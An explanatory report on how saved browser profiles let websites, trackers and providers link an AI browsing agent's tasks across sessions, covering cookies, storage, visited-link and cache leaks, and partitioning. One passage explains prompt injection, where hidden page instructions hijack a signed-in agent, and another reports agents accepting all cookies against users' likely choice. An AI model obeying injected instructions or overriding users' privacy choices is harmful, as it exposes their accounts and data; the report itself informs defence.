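# Saved browser profiles in AI browsing tools: how state links visits across sessions, and how users can delete it

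## Browser profiles and the AI tools that use them

A browser profile is the set of files in which a web browser keeps one user's cookies, site storage, cache, history and settings. Browsers keep these files mainly so that users don't have to start over when they return to a website. AI browsing tools, in which a language model operates a browser for a user, rely on the same files. If a tool keeps its profile after a task (one run or conversation in which it does something for the user), the next task can begin with the user already logged in. The saved files can also reveal that both tasks came from the same user. Recognising that two separate visits or tasks belong to one user is called cross-session linkage. The companies that can do this include the websites, the firms whose content those websites carry, and the provider (the company that runs the AI tool).

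### What a profile holds

In Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, a profile is an ordinary folder on disk. Chromium's *User Data Directory* lists history, bookmarks and cookies among the folder's contents. Mozilla's list for Firefox is longer. It includes one file that records visited pages and downloads, another for cookies, and others for saved passwords, text typed into forms, site permissions, data stored by websites, and open tabs. Firefox keeps this folder separate from the program, so uninstalling the browser does not delete it. On Linux and macOS, Chromium by default puts cached files in a parallel folder elsewhere on the disk. The profile state is whatever all these files contain at a given moment.

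Cookies are the most important saved state for linking visits. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website's server asks the browser to store and send back with later requests. Websites use cookies because HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, is mostly stateless and doesn't link one request to the next. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), a draft revision of the internet standard, describes the usual solution. The server puts a meaningless identifier in the cookie and stores the real information itself, under that identifier. When the browser sends the identifier back, the server looks up the record. After a login, the record shows whose account it is, and the user stays signed in for as long as the website accepts the cookie as proof of that login. A cookie with an expiry date can outlast a restart of the browser. The draft suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime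 for a typical session identifier, but the website decides.

Users want much of this recognition. Mozilla's *Privacy primer* gives the example of a library website, which must recognize a reader to show them the books they have borrowed.

The difficulties start when a browser is recognised across different sites. To a browser, a site is everything under one registrable domain, roughly the part of an address that an organisation registers for itself. By that rule, support.mozilla.org and developer.mozilla.org are one site, as Mozilla's *Site* explains. A third party is a company whose content, such as an advertisement, video player, login button or invisible measurement script, is embedded in another site's page. When the browser fetches that content, the third party can set and receive its own cookies. If a company has content on thousands of sites and receives the same cookie from the browser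 on each one, it can assemble a list of which of them that browser has visited.

To stop embedded third parties from recognising users across sites, browser makers use partitioning, which keeps stored data separate for each site the user visits. Browsers used to label stored data only by the address the content came from. Mozilla's *State Partitioning* describes how Firefox now also labels it by the site in the address bar. A company embedded on two sites therefore gets two separate stores, plus a third for when someone visits it directly, and an identifier it writes in one is missing from the others. Firefox makes some exceptions, such as giving a third party access to its unpartitioned cookies for 30 days after certain kinds of interaction, because some login services would otherwise break.

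According to Google's *Storage Partitioning*, Chrome has separated localStorage and IndexedDB, two stores that websites' scripts can write to, since version 115. It does not separate cookies by default. Mozilla's *Third-party cookies* notes that Chrome blocks third-party cookies only in Incognito mode or when the user changes a setting, while Firefox and Safari restrict them by default. Many AI browsing tools run on Chrome or Chromium, so they have the same cookie defaults unless their developers change them.

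### How a browser agent works

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "browser agent" for the combination of a browser and the model that makes its decisions. Writing a new browser would take a company years, so developers nearly always attach the model to a standard one, such as Chrome, Chromium or Firefox. They do this through either a browser extension or the interfaces that programmers already use to automate browsers.

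The browser and the model work in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a clinic appointment. The browser opens the clinic's page, and the software sends the model a description of it. The model returns an action, such as clicking on a date or typing a name into a box. The browser carries out the action, and the software sends the model a description of the changed page. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or pauses with a question for the user.

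This can produce two separate records. The first is the profile state. The clinic's website communicates only with the browser, not with the model, so it sets cookies and receives them back just as it would if a person were clicking. The second is the series of page descriptions sent to the model. Of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues examined, seven worked only with models on a company's servers, so what these agents read on a page leaves the user's computer even when the browser runs there. The eighth, an open-source tool called Browser Use, also lets users run a model on their own device.

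### Three places to keep the profile

Some agents, such as Google's auto browse feature for Chrome, work inside the user's everyday browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the feature can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, an extension, works the same way. These agents work with the state the user has built up over years of ordinary browsing. The files stay on the user's device, but the agent's traces mix with the user's. Cookies from a task are stored with the user's own, and the sites that auto browse visits appear in the normal Chrome history, marked with an icon. A website that already recognizes the user's browser can easily link the agent's visits to the user.

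A tool can instead start a browser on the user's device with a separate profile. This is easy because a profile is only a folder, and Chromium can be told to start from a different one. Browser Use opens the user's installed copy of Chrome this way, so the user's history and passwords do not load. 9to5Mac reports that the browser built into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also has an isolated profile. These profiles are also stored on the user's device, but they contain only data from the agent's own tasks. Cookies remain between sessions if the tool reuses the same folder. If it creates a new folder for each task, the agent arrives at each website with no stored identifier and has to log in again.

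The third possibility is a remote browser, which runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that has its own cookies, browser data and signed-in sessions, and does not use the tabs, passwords or logins in the browser on the user's device. As the user signs in to websites during tasks, a second profile builds up on the provider's servers. The user can inspect or delete it only through whatever controls the provider offers. OpenAI says that it does not store the passwords people type into its sign-in form and that the model cannot see them. The session cookies remain, however, so later tasks can use the account without the password until the session expires or the user clears it.

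Some products use both the user's own browser and a remote one. Google's Gemini Spark agent can begin a task in the user's Chrome and move to a remote browser if the user's computer goes to sleep. Google tells users that their browsing data may then be in two places, so someone who clears only one may leave data in the other.

### Who can connect two visits

*Privacy Principles*, a statement from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, distinguishes between a single site recognizing a user over several visits and recognition across different sites. For AI tools, the distinction must also cover recognition by the provider, since it takes part in every task.

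Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to book a clinic appointment and on Friday to find running shoes. The agent uses the same profile both times, and the user does not clear it in between.

The clinic's website has a record of the agent's visit on Monday. If the agent goes back in a month to change the appointment, the clinic can use a stored cookie to recognise the same browser, and if the user has an account there, the clinic also has a name. The shoe shop can likewise link Friday's visit to any later shopping. Neither business can read the other's cookies, so neither learns from the profile alone that the user dealt with the other.

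Suppose one advertising company has content on both websites. On Monday it stores an identifier while the clinic's page is open. Without partitioning, it reads the same identifier on Friday from the shoe shop's page and can conclude that a browser that visited a clinic's site is now shopping for running shoes. This is useful to the company even without the user's name. With full partitioning, the company finds no identifier on Friday and writes a second, unrelated one, although it could still recognise a return visit to either site. Starting Friday's task from a new profile would also break the connection, since Monday's identifier would be gone. The everyday browser is the worst of the three cases because the company could link both tasks to whatever the user had read in person on the evenings between.

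The provider doesn't need a cookie to connect the appointment with the shoes. It received both requests under the user's account and, if the model runs on its servers, descriptions of the clinic's and the shop's pages. It could connect the two for as long as it keeps those records, even if the user erased the profile on Tuesday. With a remote browser, it also has the cookies from both sites. Whether a provider links such records depends on its policies and the user's settings, but neither partitioning nor a fresh profile prevents it. Running the model locally would prevent it, provided the browser is also local and the tool sends no other records back.

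Visits can also be linked without the saved profile. If the agent types the same email address into the clinic's form and the shop's checkout, the two businesses, or a company that receives data from both, could use the address to match the visits. W3C considers such matching inappropriate unless the person meant to use one identity in both places, but no browser setting can enforce that once the address has been sent. Bingler and colleagues also caution that cookies are not the only way to track people across sites.

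### The case for keeping state, and the case against

The practical case for a persistent profile is strong because many useful tasks, from comparing utility tariffs to updating records in accounting software, require an account. Without a saved session, the user has to log in every time, often with a code from their phone. Repeated logins are a bigger problem when the user is away. Google says that a task in its remote browser can continue after the user's device closes, but that it pauses when a website asks for a login until the user takes over. A session saved from an earlier task avoids this pause. Starting every task without saved data prevents one kind of tracking, but it makes an agent of little use for a weekly job that is supposed to run overnight.

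The drawback of a saved profile is that it lets websites link visits across sessions. Ukani and colleagues argue that tracking an agent can leak its user's information, because some agents run on the user's main profile, and many also connect to the user's email or calendar or draw on earlier conversations. The clinic example gives a simpler reason, since the agent was making a medical appointment on the user's behalf.

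A saved session also keeps an account signed in, so whoever controls the browser next can act in that account without the password, including an agent that has gone wrong. The usual concern is prompt injection, where a web page or email contains instructions, possibly hidden from the human reader, that the model follows as though the user had given them. An agent can do much more damage this way if it is still signed in to many websites from past tasks than if it has no open sessions. Google and OpenAI both have their agents ask for confirmation before certain sensitive actions, and both say that their safeguards do not remove every risk.

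Whether saved state is worth keeping probably depends more on the website than on the tool. A bookkeeper benefits every week from a saved login to the accounting software, while a shoe shop's cookies do almost nothing for someone who buys one pair a year. A tool that keeps its whole profile saves both.

The W3C counts it as a privacy harm when a site recognises a person who reasonably expects to be using a different identity on each visit. Most people have some idea that websites remember them in an ordinary browser. But an AI tool shows an empty conversation at the start of each task, so a user could reasonably assume that the browser behind it is empty too.

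## How visited-link colours and cached images reveal browsing history

A website can use a cookie to recognise a browser that has been there before. Two other parts of a browser profile can reveal visits to different sites. The visited-link history records which links have been followed, so that the browser can show them in a different colour. The cache stores copies of images and other files so that pages load faster on a later visit. For most of the web's history, browsers used one link record and one cache for every website, which allowed one site to detect visits to another.

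### One list for every website

Browsers have coloured visited links since Mosaic in 1993, according to *Turning purple*, a history of the feature by the security company Kaspersky. By default, links the user has followed turn purple and the others stay blue, so someone working through search results can see which ones they have already opened. The browser chooses the colour by looking up the link's address in its visited-link history.

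For decades, browsers coloured visited links by checking a single global list of visited pages. Suppose someone reads a clinic's page about knee surgery and later opens a shoe shop's website that links to the same page. The browser finds the address on the list and colours the link purple, although the person has never clicked anything on the shop's site. Chrome's list was especially broad. Minutes of a browser developers' meeting (W3C, 2023) describe it as covering anything in the browsing history, including pages the user had opened from the address bar.

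The colour is meant for the person looking at the screen, but the shop's page also runs scripts in the browser. If a script can work out which colour the browser used, the shop learns whether this browser has opened the clinic's page. This doesn't involve the clinic, and blocking cookies doesn't prevent it. The script can't copy the whole history, because each link shows only whether the browser has visited one address, and the page's authors must choose the addresses in advance. But a page can hold thousands of links, and a few thousand results for banks, clinics, news sites and political parties give a fairly detailed picture of someone.

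An agent that works in the user's everyday browser exposes the user's whole link history to this kind of check, while a separate profile exposes at most the agent's own earlier tasks.

### Two decades of partial repairs

Kaspersky dates the discovery of the problem to 2002, when a script could read a link's true colour from the browser. Jackson, Bortz and two colleagues at Stanford University proposed a thorough solution in 2006. Their paper, *Protecting Browser State from Web Privacy Attacks*, starts from the principle that only the site that stores information in a browser should be able to read it. They released a Firefox extension that applied this principle to visited links, but no major browser did the same for another 19 years.

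In 2010, researchers found more than 480 popular sites using the leak to check their visitors' histories, Kaspersky reports, and some firms sold the checks as a service. Interclick, an advertising company that used them, was sued but won the case.

Mozilla's *Plugging the CSS History Leak* (2010) describes three changes Firefox's developers made to stop this leak. A script that requests a link's style now always receives the style of an unvisited link. Web designers can change only the colours of a visited link, because a script could detect a change in size or position, or the loading of an extra image. Firefox also prepares both styles for every link before choosing one, so that a visited link takes about as long to draw as an unvisited one.

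The developers mainly wanted to stop the fastest methods. A script that read styles directly could test hundreds of thousands of links a minute. Sid Stamm, who wrote the announcement, told a reader that many timing-based methods managed only tens of links a minute, and he did not promise to block every leak. One reader with a colour vision deficiency objected strongly to a rule that left colour as the only permitted sign of a visited link. Several others wanted Mozilla to exempt links to a site's own pages, since a website can see which of its pages a visitor opens anyway, an argument Google accepted 15 years later.

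Chrome and Safari gained similar protection at about the same time, but many people still ran older software. Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012), in *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace*, estimated that about a quarter of desktop browsers and a larger share of mobile browsers were still vulnerable to the direct method.

Even up-to-date browsers kept drawing visited links in a different colour, and a script can sometimes indirectly detect the extra work this takes. According to Kaspersky, a 2018 study described four new ways to do this. Two of them affected every browser the researchers tested except Tor Browser, a privacy-focused version of Firefox. One flaw let a page check up to 3,000 links a second. *Hot Pixels* (2023) reports that a page could still infer visited links in Safari.

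Zaheri, Oren and Curtmola (2025), in *Contention-Based Side Channels Enable Faster and Stealthier Browsing History Sniffing*, showed that the leak also remained in Chrome. They detected visited links from the load that drawing them puts on the processor or graphics chip. Their fastest test checked 60 addresses a second, compared with 2 a second in earlier work that relied on drawing speed. At that rate, a page could check 6,000 popular sites in under two minutes, and the user would be less likely to notice because the browser did not slow down. In Firefox, they saw signs of a leak but could not find a reliable way to exploit it.

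These laboratory demonstrations do not show how often real websites used such methods after 2010. Kaspersky says marketers exploited the leak on a large scale for 15 years, but all the commercial cases it describes date from around 2010.

### Chrome's three-part key

In April 2025, Google announced that Chrome would no longer keep a global list of visited links. From version 136, the browser stores the link address, top-level site and frame origin for each visited link (Seevers, 2025, *Making :visited more private*).

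Chrome colours a link as visited only if the link address, top-level site and frame origin all match those of an earlier click. The link address is the address of the page the link opens. The top-level site is the one shown in the address bar when the user clicks. A frame is a page embedded inside another, such as an advertisement or a video player, and its origin is the exact server address it came from. An origin is narrower than a site. For example, Mozilla's support and developer pages share a site but have different origins. If the user clicks a link in the main page rather than in a frame, Chrome records the main page's origin.

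At the W3C meeting in 2023, Seevers explained the reasons for the last two parts. Including the top-level site prevents an advertising company with frames on many websites from using one site to see what the user clicked on another. Including the frame origin prevents a website and the companies embedded in it from learning about clicks in each other's content.

Suppose a user follows a link on a health forum to a clinic's page about knee surgery. The table shows whether the browser will colour the same link as visited when it appears again.

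| Where the link appears later | With one global list | In Chrome 136 and later |
|---|---|---|
| The health forum's own page | Visited | Visited |
| An advertiser's frame on the health forum | Visited | Unvisited |
| The shoe shop's page | Visited | Unvisited |
| Another page on the clinic's website | Visited | Visited, under an exception |
| A clinic page embedded in the shoe shop's page | Visited | Unvisited |

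Chrome makes an exception for a site's links to its own pages, which can appear as visited wherever the user first clicked on them. In Seevers's example, someone first reaches a wiki's pages on chrome and brass from another website. Without the exception, the wiki's page about gold would show links to both as unvisited. Google reasons that a site's operator can already tell by other means which of its pages a browser has opened, so the link colour reveals nothing new. The exception does not apply to links to other sites, or to a frame embedded in another site's page.

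A script may still be able to detect how Chrome draws a link, but the shoe shop would learn only which links the visitor had clicked on its site and which of its own pages they had visited, and it could have recorded both directly. Seevers (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, the release notice for Chromium's developers, calls the older methods obsolete for this reason. The argument is convincing because, unlike the 2010 restrictions, it does not depend on predicting how someone might measure the colour. Google has kept those restrictions for now. Tab Atkins, who worked on the proposal, wrote in the discussion below the notice that the team plans to remove them once it is confident in the new system.

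Users lose some convenience. When Seevers asked the 2023 meeting what a purple link means, one participant answered, "I've been here." In Chrome, it now usually means that the user has followed that link from the same site. Olejnik notes in *Fixing web browser history leaks* that the new record leaves out visits from the address bar or a bookmark. A link on a news aggregator can therefore stay blue after the user has read the article. For a browser agent, this probably means that the record includes links it clicks but not pages it opens directly by address.

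The fix also has gaps on phones. Many Android apps display web pages through a component called WebView, which stores visited links in a separate system. Google left WebView out of the fix, and Seevers writes that it will need its own design. If an AI assistant's Android app opens pages in WebView, updating Chrome on the same phone does not protect the app's link history. Chrome on iPhones and iPads also lacks the fix, which depends on changes to WebKit, Apple's browser engine.

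### Firefox, Safari and AI browsers

Neither Firefox nor Safari had made the same change as of the latest published accounts, which date from 2025, so it is uncertain whether they have by late 2026. In 2017 a user, thorin, reported the leak to Firefox's developers and requested the change on Mozilla's public bug tracker, in *Key :visited per origin (first-party-isolation / partitioning for :visited)*. Years later the request was still open, with a low priority and nobody assigned to it.

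Firefox developer Emilio Cobos Álvarez wrote that partitioning would be more robust than the existing defences, but he worried that people would dislike seeing links to pages they had read appear as unvisited. In the meantime, Firefox's developers changed the browser to redraw links whether or not the user has visited them, which slows timing methods without fully stopping them.

Seevers reports that Mozilla viewed Google's proposal positively and that Apple's WebKit team gave no signal. CyberInsider wrote in 2025 that neither Mozilla nor Apple had publicly committed to a similar change. Seevers expected other browsers to follow within a couple of years, but Firefox and Safari users may not have the protection yet.

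AI tools that work inside desktop Chrome, including Google's auto browse and Anthropic's extension, get the fix with the browser. Companies that build their own AI browser from Chromium can get it too, since Seevers states that the feature needs no code from outside the open-source project. Whether a particular product has it depends on the Chromium version and settings its developers use. Part of the new code is in the full browser rather than the engine underneath, so a tool built directly on the engine would probably need additional work. The provider of a remote browser makes these choices for the user.

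Visited-link partitioning may have reached at least one browser not made by Google, the Chromium-based Brave. In a forum thread called *Can you please give us back the "Partition the Visited Link Database" flags?*, a user complains that the setting has disappeared and that they can no longer see which links they have clicked on aggregator sites. This is weak evidence, because it is a single complaint and a reply in the thread shows visited links on Reddit changing colour as expected.

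### How well a browsing history identifies a person

A leaked browsing history can reveal a person's illness, bank or political interests. It can also identify the person if few others visit the same combination of sites.

In the first large study of this, Olejnik and two colleagues ran a website that demonstrated the link-colour leak to visitors by testing their browsers for about 6,000 popular addresses. Of 368,284 people, 69% had a combination of visited sites that nobody else in the data shared. Among people with at least four detected sites, the figure was 97%. Testing for just 50 pages singled out 42% of users, and testing for 500 worked about as well as using the full list. The sample was not typical of internet users, because a website about privacy leaks attracts technical people who probably browse more than average.

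To recognise someone later, a company also needs their browsing history to stay fairly stable. Olejnik and colleagues found that 38% of repeat visitors had exactly the same result on a list of 50 sites. But this was a much smaller group, with about 1,800 people returning after one day and about 150 after two weeks.

In *Replication*, Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) repeated the study at Mozilla with about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing data. They recorded two weeks of browsing, with a week's gap between them. Using a list of popular sites, they found 48,919 distinct histories, 99% of which matched only one user each.

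This figure is a percentage of distinct histories, not of people, so 500 people who have visited only Google count as one history. About 93% of the participants had a unique history. The two percentages differ much more when an observer can see fewer sites. With only the top 100 sites on the list, 92% of the distinct histories were unique, but they belonged to only about 56% of the participants.

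The replication also tested whether a history from the first week could identify the same person in the second. The researchers compared two sets of sites, A and B, by their Jaccard distance:

1 − (number of sites in both A and B) ÷ (number of sites in A or B or both)

If someone visits 30 sites in each of two weeks, and 20 of those sites appear in both weeks, they have visited 40 different sites in total. The distance between the two weeks is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. The researchers matched each person's first-week history to the second-week history with the smallest distance from it, then checked whether both came from the same person.

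About 19,000 of the study's participants had more than 50 different sites in their full history. Using the 10,000 most popular sites, the researchers matched about half of this group correctly. Using only the top 100, they matched fewer than 10%, even though most of the distinct histories over those 100 sites belonged to only one participant. A history can be unique one week and still change too much by the next to be a useful identifier.

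The rate rose to over 80% for people who had visited more than 150 sites, though they were also in a smaller pool of 1,766, which made matching easier. Bird and colleagues estimated that reducing the pool tenfold raised the success rate by roughly 10%. But their method was deliberately simple and ignored how often and when people visited each site, so a company with better software could probably match more people.

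The few companies that see enough of the web to collect such histories include the largest advertising companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had content on 9,823 of the 10,000 most popular sites in the data, and Facebook had content on 7,348. Bird and colleagues calculated that both could identify people almost as well as someone with the complete list of visits. They called this a theoretical ability and did not accuse either company of using it. A company would first have to assemble the history, either by using another identifier such as a cookie or by exploiting a leak. Exploiting a leak carries legal risks, and the US Federal Trade Commission has brought charges against one company for doing so.

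Later studies suggest that the sites a person visits most often are especially revealing. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed one month of browsing by 2,148 people in Germany. For 95% of them, nobody else in the sample had the same four most-visited domains. With ten hours of browsing data, the researchers could match 80% of people across two periods by their top ten domains, and 90% by their top twenty.

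In *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people from much shorter records. They divided browsing into bursts with no gap longer than two seconds and trained a neural network to assign each burst to one of 2,140 users. The network was correct 89.8% of the time.

That result probably overstates what a tracker could do with a few seconds of browsing. The researchers split the bursts between training and testing at random, so the network could be trained and tested on bursts from the same day. They call the result an upper bound for this reason. They also gave the network demographic information about each user, which stays the same in every burst. Some bursts may reflect the files that a single page loads more than the user's choice of what to visit. The study also uses the same October 2018 data as Oliveira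 and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

All of these studies recorded ordinary browsing, and none tested an agent. An agent that books one appointment and buys one pair of shoes leaves a short history that shows few habits. Bird and colleagues found that people who visited fewer sites were harder to match, so a separate profile used for occasional tasks is probably harder to identify too. A profile that an agent uses for the same jobs every week could become more distinctive. If the agent uses a person's everyday browser, its visits are mixed with the habits that made people easy to recognise in these studies.

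### Why a fast image suggests an earlier visit

A cache can reveal past visits even on a page with no links. When a browser first opens the clinic's website, it downloads the clinic's logo and saves a copy. The next time it needs the logo, it can use the copy, which is usually much faster than downloading it again. If the shoe shop's page includes the same logo and the browser shares one cache across sites, a logo that loads almost at once suggests that the user has already visited the clinic's website.

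Felten and Schneider first demonstrated this timing leak in 2000, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research. Load times are less reliable evidence of a visit than a link's colour, because a fast connection can make a new image look like a saved one, and the browser may have deleted an old copy to free up space. Even so, timing can reveal details that users would not expect to share. Olejnik and colleagues cite research that used it to discover what people had in their shopping carts.

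A company can also use the cache to store an identifier. If it gives each browser a slightly different file and the browser reuses that file on another website, the company can recognise the browser much as it would with a cookie. Jackson and colleagues demonstrated this with saved images, style files and embedded pages. This method works only if the company has content on both sites, whereas a timing check can reveal a visit to the clinic without the clinic's knowledge.

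The Stanford group proposed saving each cached file under two labels, one for the site that embedded it and one for the server that supplied it. The browser can then reuse the saved copy of the clinic's logo when the clinic's website needs it again, but the first time the shoe shop's page requests that logo, the browser downloads it again and keeps a second copy for the shop. The shop therefore can't tell from the loading time whether the user has visited the clinic.

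Partitioned caches are a simple idea, but Firefox, Chrome and Safari introduced them only between 2020 and 2021, two decades after the first demonstration. According to *SoK*, the changes also covered saved web address lookups and network connections kept open for reuse. Both speed up later requests, so they could also reveal earlier visits.

A browser with a partitioned cache sometimes has to download a file it already has. If 100 websites use the same font from the same server, a browser with a shared cache needs to download it only once. With a partitioned cache, the browser downloads the font separately for each of those sites the user visits, and may keep 100 copies. Files that a website uses only on its own pages are not affected, so most of the extra downloads are fonts, scripts and images that many sites share.

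Jackson's team received no complaints about speed from the several thousand people who downloaded its extension. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the extension slowed browsing, and people who install a privacy extension may be more willing than others to accept a small delay. An AI tool that starts every task with a new profile slows browsing more, because it has to download every file again. Researchers can also use the difference in loading time to test whether a tool has kept its profile.

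### What partitioning leaves in place

Partitioning limits which websites can use stored data, but it does not delete the data. The clinic's logo stays in the cache and the link to its page stays in the visited-link history until the browser discards them or someone clears them. Someone who can open the profile itself, such as another user of the same computer, can read these records directly instead of inferring visits from colours or loading times.

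Even with partitioning, a site can still recognise a returning visitor, because the browser reuses that site's own part of the cache, including any file with an identifier in it. Similarly, *SoK* notes that partitioning prevents a tracker from restoring deleted cookies across sites, but the tracker may still recover an identifier from another copy saved for the same site. Jackson and colleagues noted in 2006 that a site could use visited links to its own pages in a similar way, and Chrome's exception keeps those links coloured.

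Websites that cooperate can get around partitioning. If the clinic's page links to the shoe shop, the clinic can include an identifier in the link's address, which the shop receives when the user clicks. According to *SoK*, more than 70% of websites add user data to links in some form. Jackson and colleagues concluded that separating stored data could not protect users from sites that work together, and that the only full protection was to turn the storage off or clear it often.

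## How cookies, localStorage and IndexedDB identify a returning user

A website can store a unique number in a cookie, localStorage or IndexedDB on one visit and read it back on the next. This reveals an earlier visit more directly than link colours or cached images do, because the site doesn't have to measure or guess anything. It works even if the browser has opened only one page before.

### Writing an identifier and reading it back

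Suppose an agent opens the clinic's website for the first time, in a profile that the tool will keep. With a cookie, recognition takes four steps:

1. The browser requests the page. It has no cookie for the clinic, so the server treats the visitor as new.
2. The server generates a long random number, starts a record under that number, and sends the number back with the page as a cookie with an expiry date.
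3. The browser saves the cookie in the profile. As the agent moves around the site, the browser sends the number with every request, and the server can add each page to the record.
4. A month later, the agent returns in a new task. The browser sends the saved number with its first request, so the server can find the old record before the page has loaded.

With localStorage, a script on the page identifies the returning user. localStorage holds pairs of names and values, such as a text size the user has chosen. The script looks for a value under a particular name. If it finds none, it generates a number and saves it there. On a later visit, it finds that number and sends it to the server. IndexedDB is a full database, which an email website might use to keep messages available offline, but a script can also use it to store a single identifying number.

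*There’s No Trick, Its Just a Simple Trick* (2020), a paper on storage for embedded content, notes that a third party can use cookies, localStorage or IndexedDB to recognise a browser.

The number identifies a browser profile rather than a person, so two people who share a browser count as one visitor, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop counts as two. Once the user logs in or types an email address, the website can add a name to the record, including earlier visits.

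### Why about 33 bits are enough

In the browsing-history studies, telling people apart required a list of visited sites, and some people's lists still matched. A website can instead assign an identifier that is unique by design and very short.

A bit is a single 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible identifiers:

- 32 bits allow 2³² = 4,294,967,296 identifiers.
- 33 bits allow 2³³ = 8,589,934,592 identifiers.

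It takes 33 bits to give each of the world's roughly eight billion people a different number. Each bit of a person's number rules out about half of the people who still match. About 7.8 million people remain after 10 bits, 7,600 after 20, seven after 30, and fewer than one on average after 33. A website can write 33 bits in six characters using uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits.

This assumes that nobody receives a number already in use. If everyone on Earth drew a 33-bit number at random, only about 39% would get one that nobody else had. Websites can avoid repeats by using longer numbers. If eight billion people each drew a random 128-bit number, the chance of any two matching would be about one in ten billion billion. A 128-bit number takes 22 characters, which fit easily in even the smallest of the browser's stores.

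### How long each store lasts

The table compares these three stores with sessionStorage, which works like localStorage but is limited to a single tab. The Safari limits come from WebKit's documentation. Most of the other lifetimes come from UIAF's *Browser Landscape*, which is a weaker source because it is an unsigned project page.

| Store | Who can read it | When it expires | Does it survive a restart? |
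|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | The website's server and, unless the site forbids it, scripts on its pages | On a date the website chooses, up to 400 days ahead in Chrome and Firefox; Safari limits cookies written by scripts to 7 days | Yes, if the cookie has an expiry date |
| localStorage | Scripts from the same origin | Never by itself; Safari deletes it after 7 days without a click, tap or key press on the site | Yes |
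| IndexedDB | Scripts from the same origin | As for localStorage | Yes |
| sessionStorage | Scripts from the same origin, in the same tab | When the tab closes | Normally no |

These are the rules for a site the user visits directly. Browsers are often stricter with embedded third parties.

A website can mark a cookie HttpOnly to hide it from scripts, which makes it harder for a malicious script to steal a login. *There's No Trick* excludes this protection from its discussion of deliberate tracking because a tracker can leave the mark off its own cookies.

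The 400-day limit rarely matters for a site the user visits regularly. The server can reset the cookie's expiry date on each visit, so an agent with a weekly job would never reach the limit. In Chrome, an identifier in localStorage has no expiry date. AI tools built on Chrome or Chromium also lack Safari's seven-day rule, so an identifier from a single task can stay in a saved profile until someone deletes it. A new task usually opens a new tab, so sessionStorage is of little use for linking tasks.

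### Third-party cookies in 2026

Whether an advertising company can recognise the same browser at the clinic and the shoe shop still depends heavily on the browser.

Chrome accepts third-party cookies by default, so a company whose content is embedded in two websites receives the same cookie on both. Google had planned to phase these cookies out and developed a set of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox, but in mid-2024 it announced that the cookies would stay on unless users chose otherwise. In October 2025 it said it would retire most of the replacements too.

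Safari blocks all third-party cookies by default. It also gives a company whose content is embedded in other websites separate localStorage and IndexedDB for each website, and deletes that storage when the user quits the browser. Firefox partitions third-party cookies by website, so the company can't use them to link a user's visits to different websites. Mozilla says this has been the default for all users since version 103.

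According to Mozilla's comparison of browsers, Microsoft Edge blocks trackers from sites the user has not visited, and Brave blocks tracking cookies. Ukani and colleagues tested partitioning and found that AI tools can be stricter or looser than the browser they are built on.

Apple took a long time to reach its current policy. Wilander, in *Privacy Features in WebKit*, dates the first restriction to 2003, when Safari stopped third parties from setting cookies unless they already had some in the browser. A social network the user had visited directly could still track them through its buttons on other websites. Wilander dates separate storage and caches for each website to 2013, years before the date the *SoK* survey gives for Safari's partitioned cache.

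Chrome partitions storage, but an embedded tracker can use a third-party cookie instead, so partitioning mainly helps people who have also turned off third-party cookies. *There's No Trick* describes the opposite gap, in which a browser blocks third-party cookies but lets trackers switch to localStorage.

A company can ask Chrome to partition its cookies, which keeps them separate for each website a user visits. This suits a customer-service chat box, which needs to save a conversation on one website but doesn't need to identify the customer on another. Partitioning is optional, so it doesn't stop a company that wants to track users across websites from leaving its cookies unpartitioned.

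### What the Storage Access API permits

Blocking and partitioning also break some features that users want. Mozilla gives the example of a company whose shop, forum and customer-service site are on three different domains but embed the same login box from a fourth. With shared cookies, a customer who logs in at the shop is also logged in at the forum. Partitioning gives the login box separate cookies on each site, so the customer has to log in again at the forum.

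The Storage Access API, a browser feature for web developers, lets the login box ask for its ordinary, unpartitioned cookies, the ones it would have if the user had opened its site directly. According to Google's *Storage Access API*, the usual conditions are that the user has already visited and used the embedded company's own site, and that the first request follows a click or tap in the embedded content. In most cases the browser then asks the user for permission. If the user agrees, the company can read these cookies from inside the other website's page.

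The rules differ between browsers:

- Safari always requires a click or tap. WebKit's *Updates to the Storage Access API* adds that the user must have used the company's own site within the last 30 days of browser use.
- Firefox skips the question for a company's first five attempts if the user has already used its site.
- Chrome skips it for websites that one organisation has declared as related. MDN's *Using the Storage Access API*, part of Mozilla's developer documentation, says that only Chrome has this exception.

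These conditions exclude most invisible trackers, because people don't visit the trackers' own sites or click on their content. They are less effective against a large social network, whose site many people use every day.

In Chrome, the API can also give a company whose content is embedded in a page access to its unpartitioned localStorage and IndexedDB. If third-party cookies are on, as they are by default, Chrome grants this access without requiring a click or showing a prompt. The company can therefore bypass Chrome's storage partitioning, but this probably makes little practical difference, since it could already recognise the browser by its cookie.

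When an agent operates the browser, it may answer these questions instead of the user. Ukani and colleagues list storage access and staying logged in to a website among the privacy decisions that an agent might make differently from its user. They did not report a test of storage access requests, but they did test cookie banners. Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies on at least one test page that had a button to refuse them. Three of the four, including at least one of the two tested versions of Browser Use, did so only when the page showed nothing else until they answered.

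### How deleted identifiers came back

A website can store copies of a user's identifier in cookies, localStorage and IndexedDB. If the user deletes only the cookie, a script can find another copy and write the same identifier into a new cookie.

In 2009, Soltani and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that some popular websites were restoring cookies that users had deleted. The sites used a second identifier, kept in the storage of Flash, an Adobe plug-in that then played most online video. Browsers' cookie controls did not cover Flash's storage at the time. In 2011, Ayenson and colleagues found a video website that also restored identifiers from the browser's cache. Browser makers later extended their deletion controls to Flash data, and the major browsers had dropped Flash by early 2021.

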